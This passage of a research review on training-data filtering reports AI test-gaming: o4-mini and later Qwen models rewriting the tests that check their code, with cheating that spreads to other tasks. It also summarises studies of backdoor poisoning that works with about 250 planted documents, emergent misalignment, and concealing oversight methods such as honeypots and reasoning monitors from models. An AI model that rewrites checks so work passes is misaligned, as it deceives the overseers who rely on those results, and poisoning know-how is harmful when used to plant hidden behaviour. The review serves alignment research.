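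The recovery was incomplete, however. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues say their result applies to this type of misalignment and may not hold for others.

Dubiński and colleagues ran a similar test with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misalignment fell almost to zero on standard questions, but it was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, when the models were told to answer as a Python string. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning. Models trained on 90% insecure code had reached 25.0% with the Python instruction, so the clean data probably removed most of the harm. But a rate of 0.41%, or about one answer in 240, is easy to miss in testing and would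 come up often in a product with millions of users.

Behaviour learned in pretraining can last longer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a harmful behaviour planted through 0.1% of the pretraining data survived clean post-training and was stronger in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that planted preferences, such as favouring one entity over a rival, instead lasted less well in larger models. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. The trends may differ because the preferences showed up in ordinary answers, which fine-tuning changes, while the harmful behaviour depended on a cue that clean data almost never contains.

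### Cheating that grew from 1.2% of the examples

Later training can also increase the harm. In *Countdown-Code*, models write code to solve arithmetic puzzles and can also edit the tests that check it. The researchers collected about 16,000 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 187, had passed by cheating. Nobody had told o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes rewrote the tests when it couldn't find a solution.

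The researchers first put eight models through reinforcement learning without these examples, and two of them learned to cheat. They then trained the other six on the o4-mini solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning. These six almost never cheated when the reinforcement learning began, but two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, soon learned to. Their cheating rates peaked at 80% to 90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the same examples and hardly ever cheated.

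Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes tries. The cheating examples probably made the two Qwen models a little more likely to try cheating, and the tests then rewarded every successful attempt. Removing those examples beforehand kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any remedy the researchers tried.

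The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards. There, the model wrote code that fitted only the test cases it could see, instead of rewriting the tests. The paper interprets this as a sign that models learn a general tendency to exploit tests, not just one trick. A developer who measured the harm of the 187 examples right after fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning, would have estimated it as close to zero.

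### Whether the count or the share matters

Researchers used to describe poisoning, the deliberate planting of bad training data, by the share of the data that was poisoned. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, found that poisoning 0.001% of the pretraining data was enough for one simple attack. If an attack's success depends on that share, a larger training set offers some protection, because an attacker has to plant more documents to reach the same share.

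*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that adding clean data did not protect models from a fixed number of bad documents. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At every model size, the attack worked with 250 documents but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. The number of bad examples also determined whether the attack worked in fine-tuning, where the amount of clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

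This is a problem for a developer who only caps a filter's admission rate. A filter that catches 99% of 25,000 such documents still admits 250, which would be enough.

*Countdown-Code* found that models generally started to cheat earlier when their training data contained more cheating, but its test can't show whether the share or the number of cheating examples was responsible. The researchers trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating, so the number of cheating examples also rose, from 100 to 200 to 400. With more cheating examples, two of the three models also ended up cheating more. The paper attributes these results to the share and contrasts them with the result from Souly and colleagues.

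In the main experiment, Llama 3.2 3B saw about 187 cheating examples among 15,599 and cheated less than 20% of the time. When it saw only 100 among 2,000 in the other experiment, it eventually cheated about 80% of the time. Fewer bad examples did more harm when mixed with fewer good ones, although the two experiments also differed in the total amount of training.

The two sets of results may be compatible. In *Countdown-Code*, the honest and dishonest examples involve the same kind of puzzle, so every honest solution teaches the model not to cheat there. The same is true of good and bad advice in the experiments by Wang and Ouyang, where small shares of bad data did little visible harm. In the poisoning experiments, only the bad documents contain the trigger phrase, so extra clean text does little to counteract them. The fish recipes are a similar case, because every fish recipe was poisonous.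 If so, the share of bad examples matters when good examples cover the same situations, and otherwise it is the number of bad examples that matters. Nobody has tested this directly across all these settings.

If the harm from bad examples depends on their share of the training data, losing good examples can make the remaining bad ones more harmful. Suppose a filter is so strict with medical text that it discards a lot of sound health advice, but it misses advice that is only subtly wrong. The bad advice then makes up a larger share of the health advice the model learns from, even if the filter improves the dataset as a whole.

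Neither measure gives a fixed limit. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text depends on its size and how far its training has progressed. The 250-document result also comes from experiments that deliberately planted narrow behaviours. Bad data that reaches a training set by accident is usually more varied, and a model may need more of it to learn any one habit.

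### Which bad examples do the most harm

Even within one kind of bad data, some examples matter much more than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to test questions were then misaligned. They estimated how strongly each example had pushed the model towards misaligned answers, then removed a fifth of the data and retrained, repeating each test with 12 random variations.

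Removing a random fifth of the training examples made almost no difference to the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The least influential examples were still bad advice, and a model trained only on them still became misaligned, but they seem to have diluted the effect of worse ones.

The total amount of bad advice mattered surprisingly little. A random 5% of it, about 295 examples, caused slightly more misalignment than all 5,900, although 1% was too little to have much effect. A filter that cut this dataset from 5,900 bad examples to 300 would not have reduced misalignment by this measure. These sets contained no good examples to counteract the bad ones, so the result is consistent with the 25% and 75% thresholds in mixed data.

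The most damaging examples are hard to recognise, which makes it hard to target them with a filter. Paulo and colleagues found that influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but these traits explained only part of the effect. A safety classifier separated bad advice from good almost perfectly but was worse at identifying which bad advice did the most damage. Influence scores from one model also worked less well for filtering another model's training data.

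The bad examples a filter misses may be no less harmful than the ones it catches. Filters are more likely to miss subtle errors, and Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

### From measured harm to a cost ratio

The *Countdown-Code* results allow a rough estimate of the harm per bad example. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved about 78% of the puzzles when trained without the cheating examples. When trained with them, it cheated more than 96% of the time, so it solved at most 4%. That is a loss of at least 74 percentage points from about 187 bad examples, or 0.4 points each. The other 15,412 examples added at most 78 points in total, or 0.005 points each. On average, a bad example lowered the solve rate about 80 times as much as a good example raised it.

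When 2% of the pool was bad, the looser of the two filters compared earlier was the better choice up to a ratio of 136, so a ratio of 80 would favour it. But in the same data, the ratio is close to zero for Llama 3.1 8B, which never started cheating. The 80 is also an average, and since each additional good example adds less value, the ratio for the next one lost could be much higher.

For pretraining, the experiments measure the amount of bad text but not how harmful its effects are. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) out of 260 billion. If a developer would give up 1% of the good text to avoid the planted behaviour, each bad token is as harmful as losing about 6,200 good ones. At 0.1%, the ratio is about 620. Preventing gibberish after a rare phrase might not justify losing even 0.1% of the good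 text, but preventing a hidden willingness to carry out harmful commands could justify losing much more.

These averages also hide the uneven growth in harm discussed earlier. The attack still works when the planted documents are cut from 500 to 250, but fails when they are cut to 100. For GPT-4o trained on insecure code, reducing that code from 90% of the data to 20% achieves little when prompts resemble it, and most of the benefit comes from removing the last 20%. On ordinary questions, the damage in the Ouyang experiments was small up to 25% bad data and severe at 75%. A ratio measured in one of these ranges would be badly wrong in another.

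The evidence supports a wide range of ratios. A ratio close to zero is reasonable for scattered errors among plentiful good answers to the same kinds of question. A ratio around 100 is reasonable for examples of cheating that later reinforcement learning will reward, at least until the developer knows whether the model learns to cheat from them. Ratios in the thousands are defensible for rare, severe behaviour that depends on a cue and that no clean example contradicts. Before choosing a ratio, a developer should measure the harm after the last stage of training, using prompts that resemble the bad data, because the lowest estimates came from tests that were run before that stage or used prompts unlike the bad data.

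## Filtering pretraining data

Strict filtering is easiest to defend in pretraining, where raw data is most plentiful. Several teams have trained models with and without a filter and measured the gains and losses.

### How developers build a filter

A developer begins by defining what to remove. Existing labels sometimes make this easy. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi), according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Web text has no such labels, so the developer has to decide where the category ends. Rathi and Radford, who removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, counted symptoms, treatments and virology as medical, but not psychology, public health or pregnancy. If the category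 is too broad or too narrow, even a perfect classifier will remove good documents or keep bad ones.

The developer then collects labelled examples and trains a classifier on them. The examples need to resemble the data the classifier will filter. *Deep Ignorance* started from about 24,000 papers related to biological threats and 66,000 papers on general biology. But the same knowledge can appear online in articles, lectures and exam questions, so the researchers had a language model rewrite papers in those forms and trained the classifier on the rewrites too.

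After choosing a threshold as described earlier, the developer runs the filter over the whole pool. Running a classifier on hundreds of millions of documents takes a lot of computation, so *Deep Ignorance* screened them with a word list first. Of the pretraining documents, 91.6% passed this screen and never needed the classifier. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

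The developer trains one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, with the same settings, and compares them. A third model, trained on data with the same amount removed at random, helps separate the effect of what the filter removed from the effect of having less data.

### The filter for DALL·E 2

In 2022, OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of how it filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for DALL·E 2. It is also an early explicit statement that the two filtering errors are not equally serious. OpenAI prioritized removing every bad image over keeping every good one, because it could teach the model new things later but would struggle to make it forget.

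The company began with a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category. One way it improved its classifiers was to reduce the number of harmless images they rejected. It temporarily set the threshold so strictly that they flagged nearly every bad image and many good ones, and people then labelled the flagged images. Most were harmless, so the labels provided training examples of images the classifiers were rejecting by mistake.

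Checking only the images that OpenAI's classifiers rejected couldn't reveal the bad ones they missed. To find those, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and noted which known bad images they tended to miss. It then searched the unlabelled pool for similar images and had people label them. Anyone auditing a filter faces the same problem, because the bad signals it admitted are not among the items it rejected.

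OpenAI's final filter removed about 5% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, or at least 10 million. OpenAI acknowledged that most of the removed images didn't violate its content policy, so the bad images the filter caught made up at most 2.5% of the dataset.

To test the filter, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The filtered model produced less explicit content, as intended, but it also responded differently to harmless prompts. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced men almost exclusively.

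OpenAI looked for the cause by counting words in the image captions. The filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The company suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers may have been biased.

By these figures, the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by only about 9%, which seems too little to make nearly every chief executive male. The filter distorted what the model learned, perhaps by removing a larger share of women from images relevant to this prompt, or by slightly shifting the data in a way that the model then exaggerated.

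OpenAI also removed nearly a quarter of the dataset because the images were near-duplicates of others. It worried that this would hurt the model, since some near-duplicates differed in meaningful ways, such as pictures of the same clock at different times, but human raters slightly preferred the model trained on the smaller dataset. The share of data removed is a poor guide to the harm, since removing only 5% changed how the model depicted people.

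### Reweighting the images that remain

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by making some of the surviving images count more in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, using equal numbers from each, and gave every image x the weight

weight(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. When a filter accepts a fraction a(x) of one kind of image and a fraction A of all images, it multiplies that kind's share of the data by a(x) / A. The weight for that kind is A / a(x), which reverses the shift.

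OpenAI gives the example of a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, which leaves two cats for every dog. Weighting each image by the filter's overall acceptance rate (37.5%) divided by its acceptance rate for that animal restores the even split. Dogs get a weight of 0.375 / 0.25 = 1.5 and cats get 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75, so each dog counts twice as much as each cat.

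The classifier that sets the weights must not be too accurate. Every surviving image passed the filter, so a classifier that learned the filter's exact rule would give them all the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI used a simple classifier that could recognise broad kinds of image but not predict the filter's decision on each image.

OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the weights, and the model then behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased prompts OpenAI had found. For a more thorough check, the company counted the caption words again, multiplying each by the weight of its image. The frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original levels. The fine-tuning result supports the company's premise that later training can make up for lost good signals, although the fix only worked because OpenAI had noticed the problem.

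Reweighting can't restore a kind of image that the filter has removed completely, and it relies on the surviving images of women being similar to the lost ones. It may also increase the harm from bad images that slipped through, because they probably look like the kinds of images the filter removes most often, and surviving images of those kinds get the highest weights.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for important subcategories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). This provided more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women, though the card gives no figures for either. DALL·E 3 also had other safeguards, including classifiers that checked prompts and finished images. These would have reduced the harm from admitting a bad training image, which is another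 reason to accept a looser filter, though OpenAI doesn't mention it.

### Removing knowledge about biological threats

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether a filter could prevent a language model from learning about biological threats. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. They tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about harmless facts related to dangerous knowledge, to avoid testing the dangerous knowledge itself.

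The word list contained 6,178 terms that a language model had extracted from the threat-related papers. On a test set, it flagged 98% of the threat-related documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The list included terms that can also appear in harmless documents, such as "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies". Rejecting every document that contained at least two terms removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of those in the final stage.

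A milder filter sent these documents to a classifier and rejected only those in which some passage scored above 0.0105. If the scores were accurate probabilities, this threshold would imply that admitting one bad document does as much harm as losing about 94 good ones. The researchers wanted to err on the side of removing too much, and settled on a threshold that removed about 5% of the final-stage documents. They didn't derive it from an estimate of the relative harms.

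They also built a version with a threshold of 0.5, which removed 0.94% of the web documents and 2.02% of the final-stage documents. Of the web documents that the word list rejected, the classifier therefore rated about eight in nine as more likely harmless than not.

The table compares the unfiltered model with four combinations of the word list and the stricter classifier threshold. Each question in the tests of threat-related knowledge has four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25%. The multiple-choice version shows the model all four answers together, while the completion version has it rate each one separately, which makes the right answer harder to guess from the wording. The general score averages four standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

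| Filter on web text | Filter in final stage | Threat-related, multiple choice | Threat-related, completion | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

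Every filter reduced threat-related knowledge to about the level of guessing on the completion test, and none lowered the general score much. The gains in the general score come largely from one reading test and may be chance variation between training runs.

Using the word list alone in both stages lowered the average of the two threat-related scores by only 0.6 percentage points more than adding the classifier did, although it removed nearly twice as many final-stage documents. This comparison leaves out the looser threshold of 0.5, so the results don't show how much milder the filter could have been.

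Two features of the experiment reduced the harm from losing documents. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. When they used the classifier in the final stage, they also replaced rejected documents with scientific documents it had approved, which kept the share of science about the same. A developer who is short of data, or who doesn't rebalance it, might lose more. Broad benchmarks could also miss damage in the fields closest to the filtered topic.

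The benefit was also hard to undo. The researchers fine-tuned the models on threat-related papers for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, and the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by safety methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those safety methods, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful text.

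The filtered models could still use threat-related information supplied in the prompt, and they answered well when the researchers put the abstract of a relevant paper before each question. A model with a search tool could find the same kind of text. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the supplied abstracts, so the two methods complement each other. But neither method, nor the two combined, held up when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstract with each question.

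Even a clean dataset may not eliminate the unwanted behaviour. *No Safe Dose* found that image generators trained on data with no detected unsafe images still produced some unsafe ones. To check whether missed images were responsible, the researchers rebuilt the dataset with stricter and different definitions of "safe", but the generators still produced unsafe images. When they used real images instead of synthetic ones, the unsafe rate rose to 23.1%. A developer should therefore compare a filter's results with those from the cleanest available data, because once the two match, tightening the threshold only loses more good data.

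### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document often contains both wanted and unwanted text. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, a document classifier flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token. Filtering whole documents therefore discards some non-medical text and still admits some medical text.

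Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, in two ways. Masking keeps the medical tokens as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Removal is more thorough but leaves gaps in the text.

To compare the approaches, the researchers trained models with 521 million parameters and varied the thresholds so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same reduction in medical ability, token filtering did less harm to the models' ability to predict papers in biology, a closely related field that the researchers wanted to preserve. Token filtering therefore gives developers better tradeoffs to choose from when they set the threshold.

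The advantage grew with model size. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. Because masking interferes directly with predicting text, Rathi and Radford also tested the models on exam questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects, except for a slight drop in biology with token filtering.

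The models sometimes answered questions even when filtering had removed the information they needed. When asked how adults get botulism, a kind of food poisoning, a model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. If a filter is strict enough to remove useful health information too, users may get confident nonsense instead of being told that the model lacks the answer.

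#### Labels and thresholds

Token filtering requires a label for every token, but no dataset has these labels. Rathi and Radford identified 600 internal features of an existing language model that responded to medical content, and used them to label a sample of tokens. They then used the sample to train a much smaller classifier that took little enough compute to run over all the training text. Its labels differed from the sample's about 11% of the time.

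One experiment measured the effect of worse labels by flipping some of this classifier's decisions at random. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, though further errors had progressively smaller effects. Random flipping makes the filter remove more non-medical tokens and let through more medical ones, but the loss of effectiveness on medicine must come mainly from the medical tokens let through.

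Their main experiments used the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall but does not reflect how harmful each error is. They also tested stricter thresholds, which removed more medical knowledge but made the models worse at everything else. Larger models could make up for some of that loss by learning more from the remaining data.

Rathi and Radford conclude that even a poor classifier can be an effective filter if the developer sets a strict threshold and trains a large enough model. Their evidence is indirect, because they tested the strict thresholds with their best classifier. A poor classifier would have to discard more good text to catch the same amount of medical text, and the experiment doesn't show how much more.

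The labels don't need to be very detailed. When each token was given the label of the document or sentence it came from, the resulting classifiers were only slightly worse. A large token classifier trained on labels from a small, weak one could also outperform it. Document classifiers trained this way did worse than the weak classifier that labeled their data.

### Training lost knowledge back in

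OpenAI's reason for strict filtering was that a developer can teach the model more later. Rathi and Radford similarly argue that a company could offer the filtered model to the public and train the missing knowledge back into a copy for trusted users only. They base this on an experiment in which filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training, so most of the benefit comes from filtering early. But those models had already trained on medical text before filtering began, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how quickly a model filtered from the start would learn the missing knowledge later.

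*DETER* (2026) measures how much further training it takes to undo the filtering of medical text. The largest filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict them as well as an unfiltered model, compared with the roughly 21 billion tokens used in pretraining. The paper proposes a stronger method, suppression, which uses medical text during pretraining to push the model away from medical knowledge. With suppression, the model needed about 2.1 million tokens to recover.

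A developer who loses useful text to the filter can easily restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. Anyone else who can fine-tune the model can do the same, which makes the filter less reliable for safety. Suppression makes recovery harder for both, but it can also increase the harm from wrongly flagging a harmless document. The model may lose that document from ordinary training and also be trained away from knowledge the developer wanted. *DETER* didn't vary the classifier's accuracy, so the size of this effect is unknown.

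The 100,000-token result seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, whose models resisted training on about 300 million tokens. The difference may come partly from what the two papers measured. A model can quickly get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of particular facts, which a model is less likely to learn from a small sample. If that is right, a developer can restore general fluency in a field with little data, but may need much more to restore detailed knowledge.

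How hard it is to restore filtered knowledge also depends on who has the data. *Deep Ignorance* notes that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and that genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. A developer can keep the documents that the filter rejected, so if only the developer can fine-tune the model, lost knowledge is relatively easy to restore and the filter remains useful. Once the developer releases the model's weights, the filter protects only as long as outsiders lack good data or the will to use it.

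### Whether models need some bad data

Some researchers object that a model may need to see bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. In 2025, Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues separately trained language models on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. According to *Deep Ignorance*, both groups found that, after safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate with hostile prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. *Deep Ignorance* also tested the models from Maini and colleagues and found that the filtered versions weren't consistently better at resisting harmful fine-tuning, and that prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour could still elicit it.

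If toxic text makes later safety training work better, it isn't a bad signal in that setting, and a developer would do better to keep some of it than to look for the right threshold. A developer can also mark toxic text instead of rejecting it, so that the model can learn what it is without treating it as normal. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work that did this with special tokens.

*Deep Ignorance* suggests that the objection applies to tendencies, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, but not to precise knowledge. A model can be toxic without knowing any particular fact, but it can't describe a laboratory technique it has never encountered. This explanation fits the results so far, though the researchers present it as speculation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that filtering seems to work better for broad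 areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

Rathi and Radford tested the objection for medical knowledge by training their models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. So removing the knowledge didn't prevent safety training from working, but the method of removal made a large difference.

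Their explanation is that the model only has to notice words it has rarely or never been trained on. That wouldn't work for toxicity, because toxic sentences consist mostly of words that also appear in harmless ones, and a model needs experience of both to tell them apart. They also confirmed a weakness that this explanation predicts. Small models trained with token filtering could tell medical text from other text, but were much worse than unfiltered models at telling neurology from infectious disease. Filtering both topics would probably make it harder for a developer to teach the model to answer questions about strokes but refuse questions about pathogens.

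Sometimes the same text teaches both wanted and unwanted skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of hacking, where attack and defence draw on much of the same knowledge. Researchers don't yet know whether filtering can limit one without damaging the other. Better classifiers wouldn't settle the question, because a single document may teach both an attack and how to stop it.

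### Text about misaligned AI

Another proposal is to filter what models read about AI. Stories in which AI systems deceive or attack people might lead a model to expect such behaviour of itself. Rathi and Radford list several papers on this idea, including a 2026 paper by Tice and colleagues whose title states that "AI discourse causes self-fulfilling (mis)alignment". Rathi and Radford also discuss removing information that could help a model evade its developers, such as descriptions of honeypots (fake opportunities to misbehave) and of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning.

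They expect their results to carry over to text about monitoring methods and text about AI systems turning on people, but they tested neither. The evidence on toxicity is a reason to treat the two differently. How a particular monitoring method works is precise knowledge, and a model that has never read about it may be unable to plan around it. A general expectation that AI systems turn on people is closer to a tendency, and a model could form it from many scattered sources.

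Filtering out stories about misaligned AI would also remove good signals. Much of the writing on the subject explains why the behaviour is wrong or how to detect it, and a model that helps with safety research would need to understand this material. A developer could reduce the number of such stories, or add accounts of AI systems behaving well, before deciding to remove the subject altogether. The outcome to measure is deceptive behaviour that survives safety training, since a model's knowledge of the subject doesn't show how it will act.

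### What developers disclose

Developers have published little about how strictly they filter. In 2025, *Deep Ignorance* found that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful text from their pretraining data, but none explained precisely what or how much they removed, how they removed it, or how they checked the result. A year later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still described the lack of figures on how much data was filtered, and how much computing power this took, as an obstacle to comparing models.

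Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes how the company pretrained Beam, a model whose weights it planned to release, on 23.8 trillion tokens. The safety filtering it describes removed duplicates, sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and sensitive personal information. The report doesn't give these filters' thresholds, their error rates or the share of data they removed, and it leaves filters for specific harms to future work. It is much more specific about safety elsewhere, giving refusal rates to a tenth of a percentage point.

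With so little information, nobody outside the company can work out the filter's operating point, or how much worse that point implies it is to admit a bad document than to lose a good one. OpenAI's 2022 account was also incomplete, but in it OpenAI gave the share of images removed, admitted that most were harmless and reported the uneven effect on men and women. Those details showed that the filter was strict and that its losses weren't random. A developer could publish similar information about a text filter, along with error rates on an audited sample, without releasing the dangerous documents themselves.

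## Filtering human preference data and reward scores in RLHF

A developer using RLHF has far less data to spare than one filtering web text. The developer can remove doubtful preference pairs before training the reward model, which changes what it learns, and can treat the reward model's scores with caution afterwards, which limits the damage from its mistakes. Many recent experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, so only the pairs can be filtered.

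### How a wrong label cancels a right one

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores r of two answers into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training moves the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. Early on, when the scores are nearly equal, a label for A raises A's lead by as much as a label for B lowers it, so a wrong label cancels a right one. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the net signal per pair is

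(1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides data for a rough estimate of ε. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. If each person had a fixed preference and made independent mistakes in each session, the error rate ε would be 20%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Each pair would then carry 60% of the signal of a correctly labelled one.

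Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs with 25% wrong labels, and keeps only the 6,000 on which annotators agreed most, where 10% are wrong.

| | All 10,000 pairs | 6,000 kept | 4,000 dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels | 7,500 | 5,400 | 2,100 |
| Wrong labels | 2,500 | 600 | 1,900 |
| Net signal | 5,000 | 4,800 | 200 |
| Net signal / √pairs | 50 | 62 | 3 |

The last row matters because random errors don't fully cancel, and the remainder grows with the square root of the number of pairs. By that measure, dropping 40% of the data helps, even though the filter discards more correct labels than wrong ones. But if more than about 18% of the 6,000 kept pairs were mislabeled, keeping all the data would be better.

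By the same arithmetic, adding a few pairs to the 6,000 improves the last row only if fewer than 30% of their labels are wrong, because their net signal must exceed half the current average of 0.8. A 30% cutoff implies that admitting a wrong label does about 2.3 times as much harm as losing a right one. This ratio is far below the 100 or more that seemed reasonable for examples of cheating.

This assumes that the pairs are interchangeable. If the 4,000 dropped pairs were the only ones about medical advice, the reward model would have no examples of medical advice to learn from, however clean the other 6,000 were.

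### Dropping doubtful pairs

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four common datasets. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each version of the data and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The most consistent method removed a pair when more than half of six public reward models scored the rejected answer higher.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged labels flipped |
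|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

GPT-4o judged the model trained without the flagged pairs to be at least as good as the model trained on the uncleaned data in 65% to 77% of comparisons. These percentages include ties, so a result above 50% doesn't prove an improvement.

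Flipping the flagged labels can beat dropping the pairs only if more than half of those labels are wrong. In the worked example, 47.5% of the dropped labels were wrong, so flipping them all would subtract 200 from the net signal. Yeh and Li also found that many flagged HelpSteer2 pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, which relabelling can't fix.

The case for flipping flagged pairs instead of dropping them is stronger when the filter is more accurate. Labels flipped by the two-model filter in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) matched human judgement 92% of the time, which makes each flipped pair worth 0.84 of a correct one. With an older reward model, only 57% matched, and a flipped pair was worth 0.14. A developer can measure the match rate on a few hundred flagged pairs before choosing between flipping and dropping.

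How much to remove is less clear. Yeh and Li recommend removing 20% to 30% of the pairs, based on filters that remove a fixed share. But when they filtered by the reward gap (the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's), every cut from 10% to 40% lowered the average score on UltraFeedback.

#### Difficult pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) filtered preference pairs by difficulty in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They trained models on half of the pairs, measured their error in predicting the labels of the other half, and kept the 50% of all pairs with the lowest error. On UltraFeedback, this raised Mistral 7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% to 28.9%, and Llama 3 8B's from 15.5% to 25.3%. Some of the gain came from longer answers, which judges tend to favour. With a correction for length, the gains were 12.0 and 6.7 percentage points.

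Most of the difficult pairs don't seem to have been mislabelled. In a test on another dataset of about 7,000 pairs, flipping the labels of the hardest 40% didn't prevent the loss of performance. The best share of pairs to keep there rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. A correctly labelled pair can therefore be useless or harmful to a small model but help a larger one, so a developer who reuses a smaller model's threshold on a larger model may discard good data.

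*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Selecting difficult pairs worked better than selecting pairs with a clear margin, both for reward models and for DPO. The two papers may define difficulty differently. The error that Gao and colleagues measured is largest when a model confidently ranks two answers the wrong way round, whereas a small reward gap means the model scores the two answers about equally.

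#### Margins and agreement

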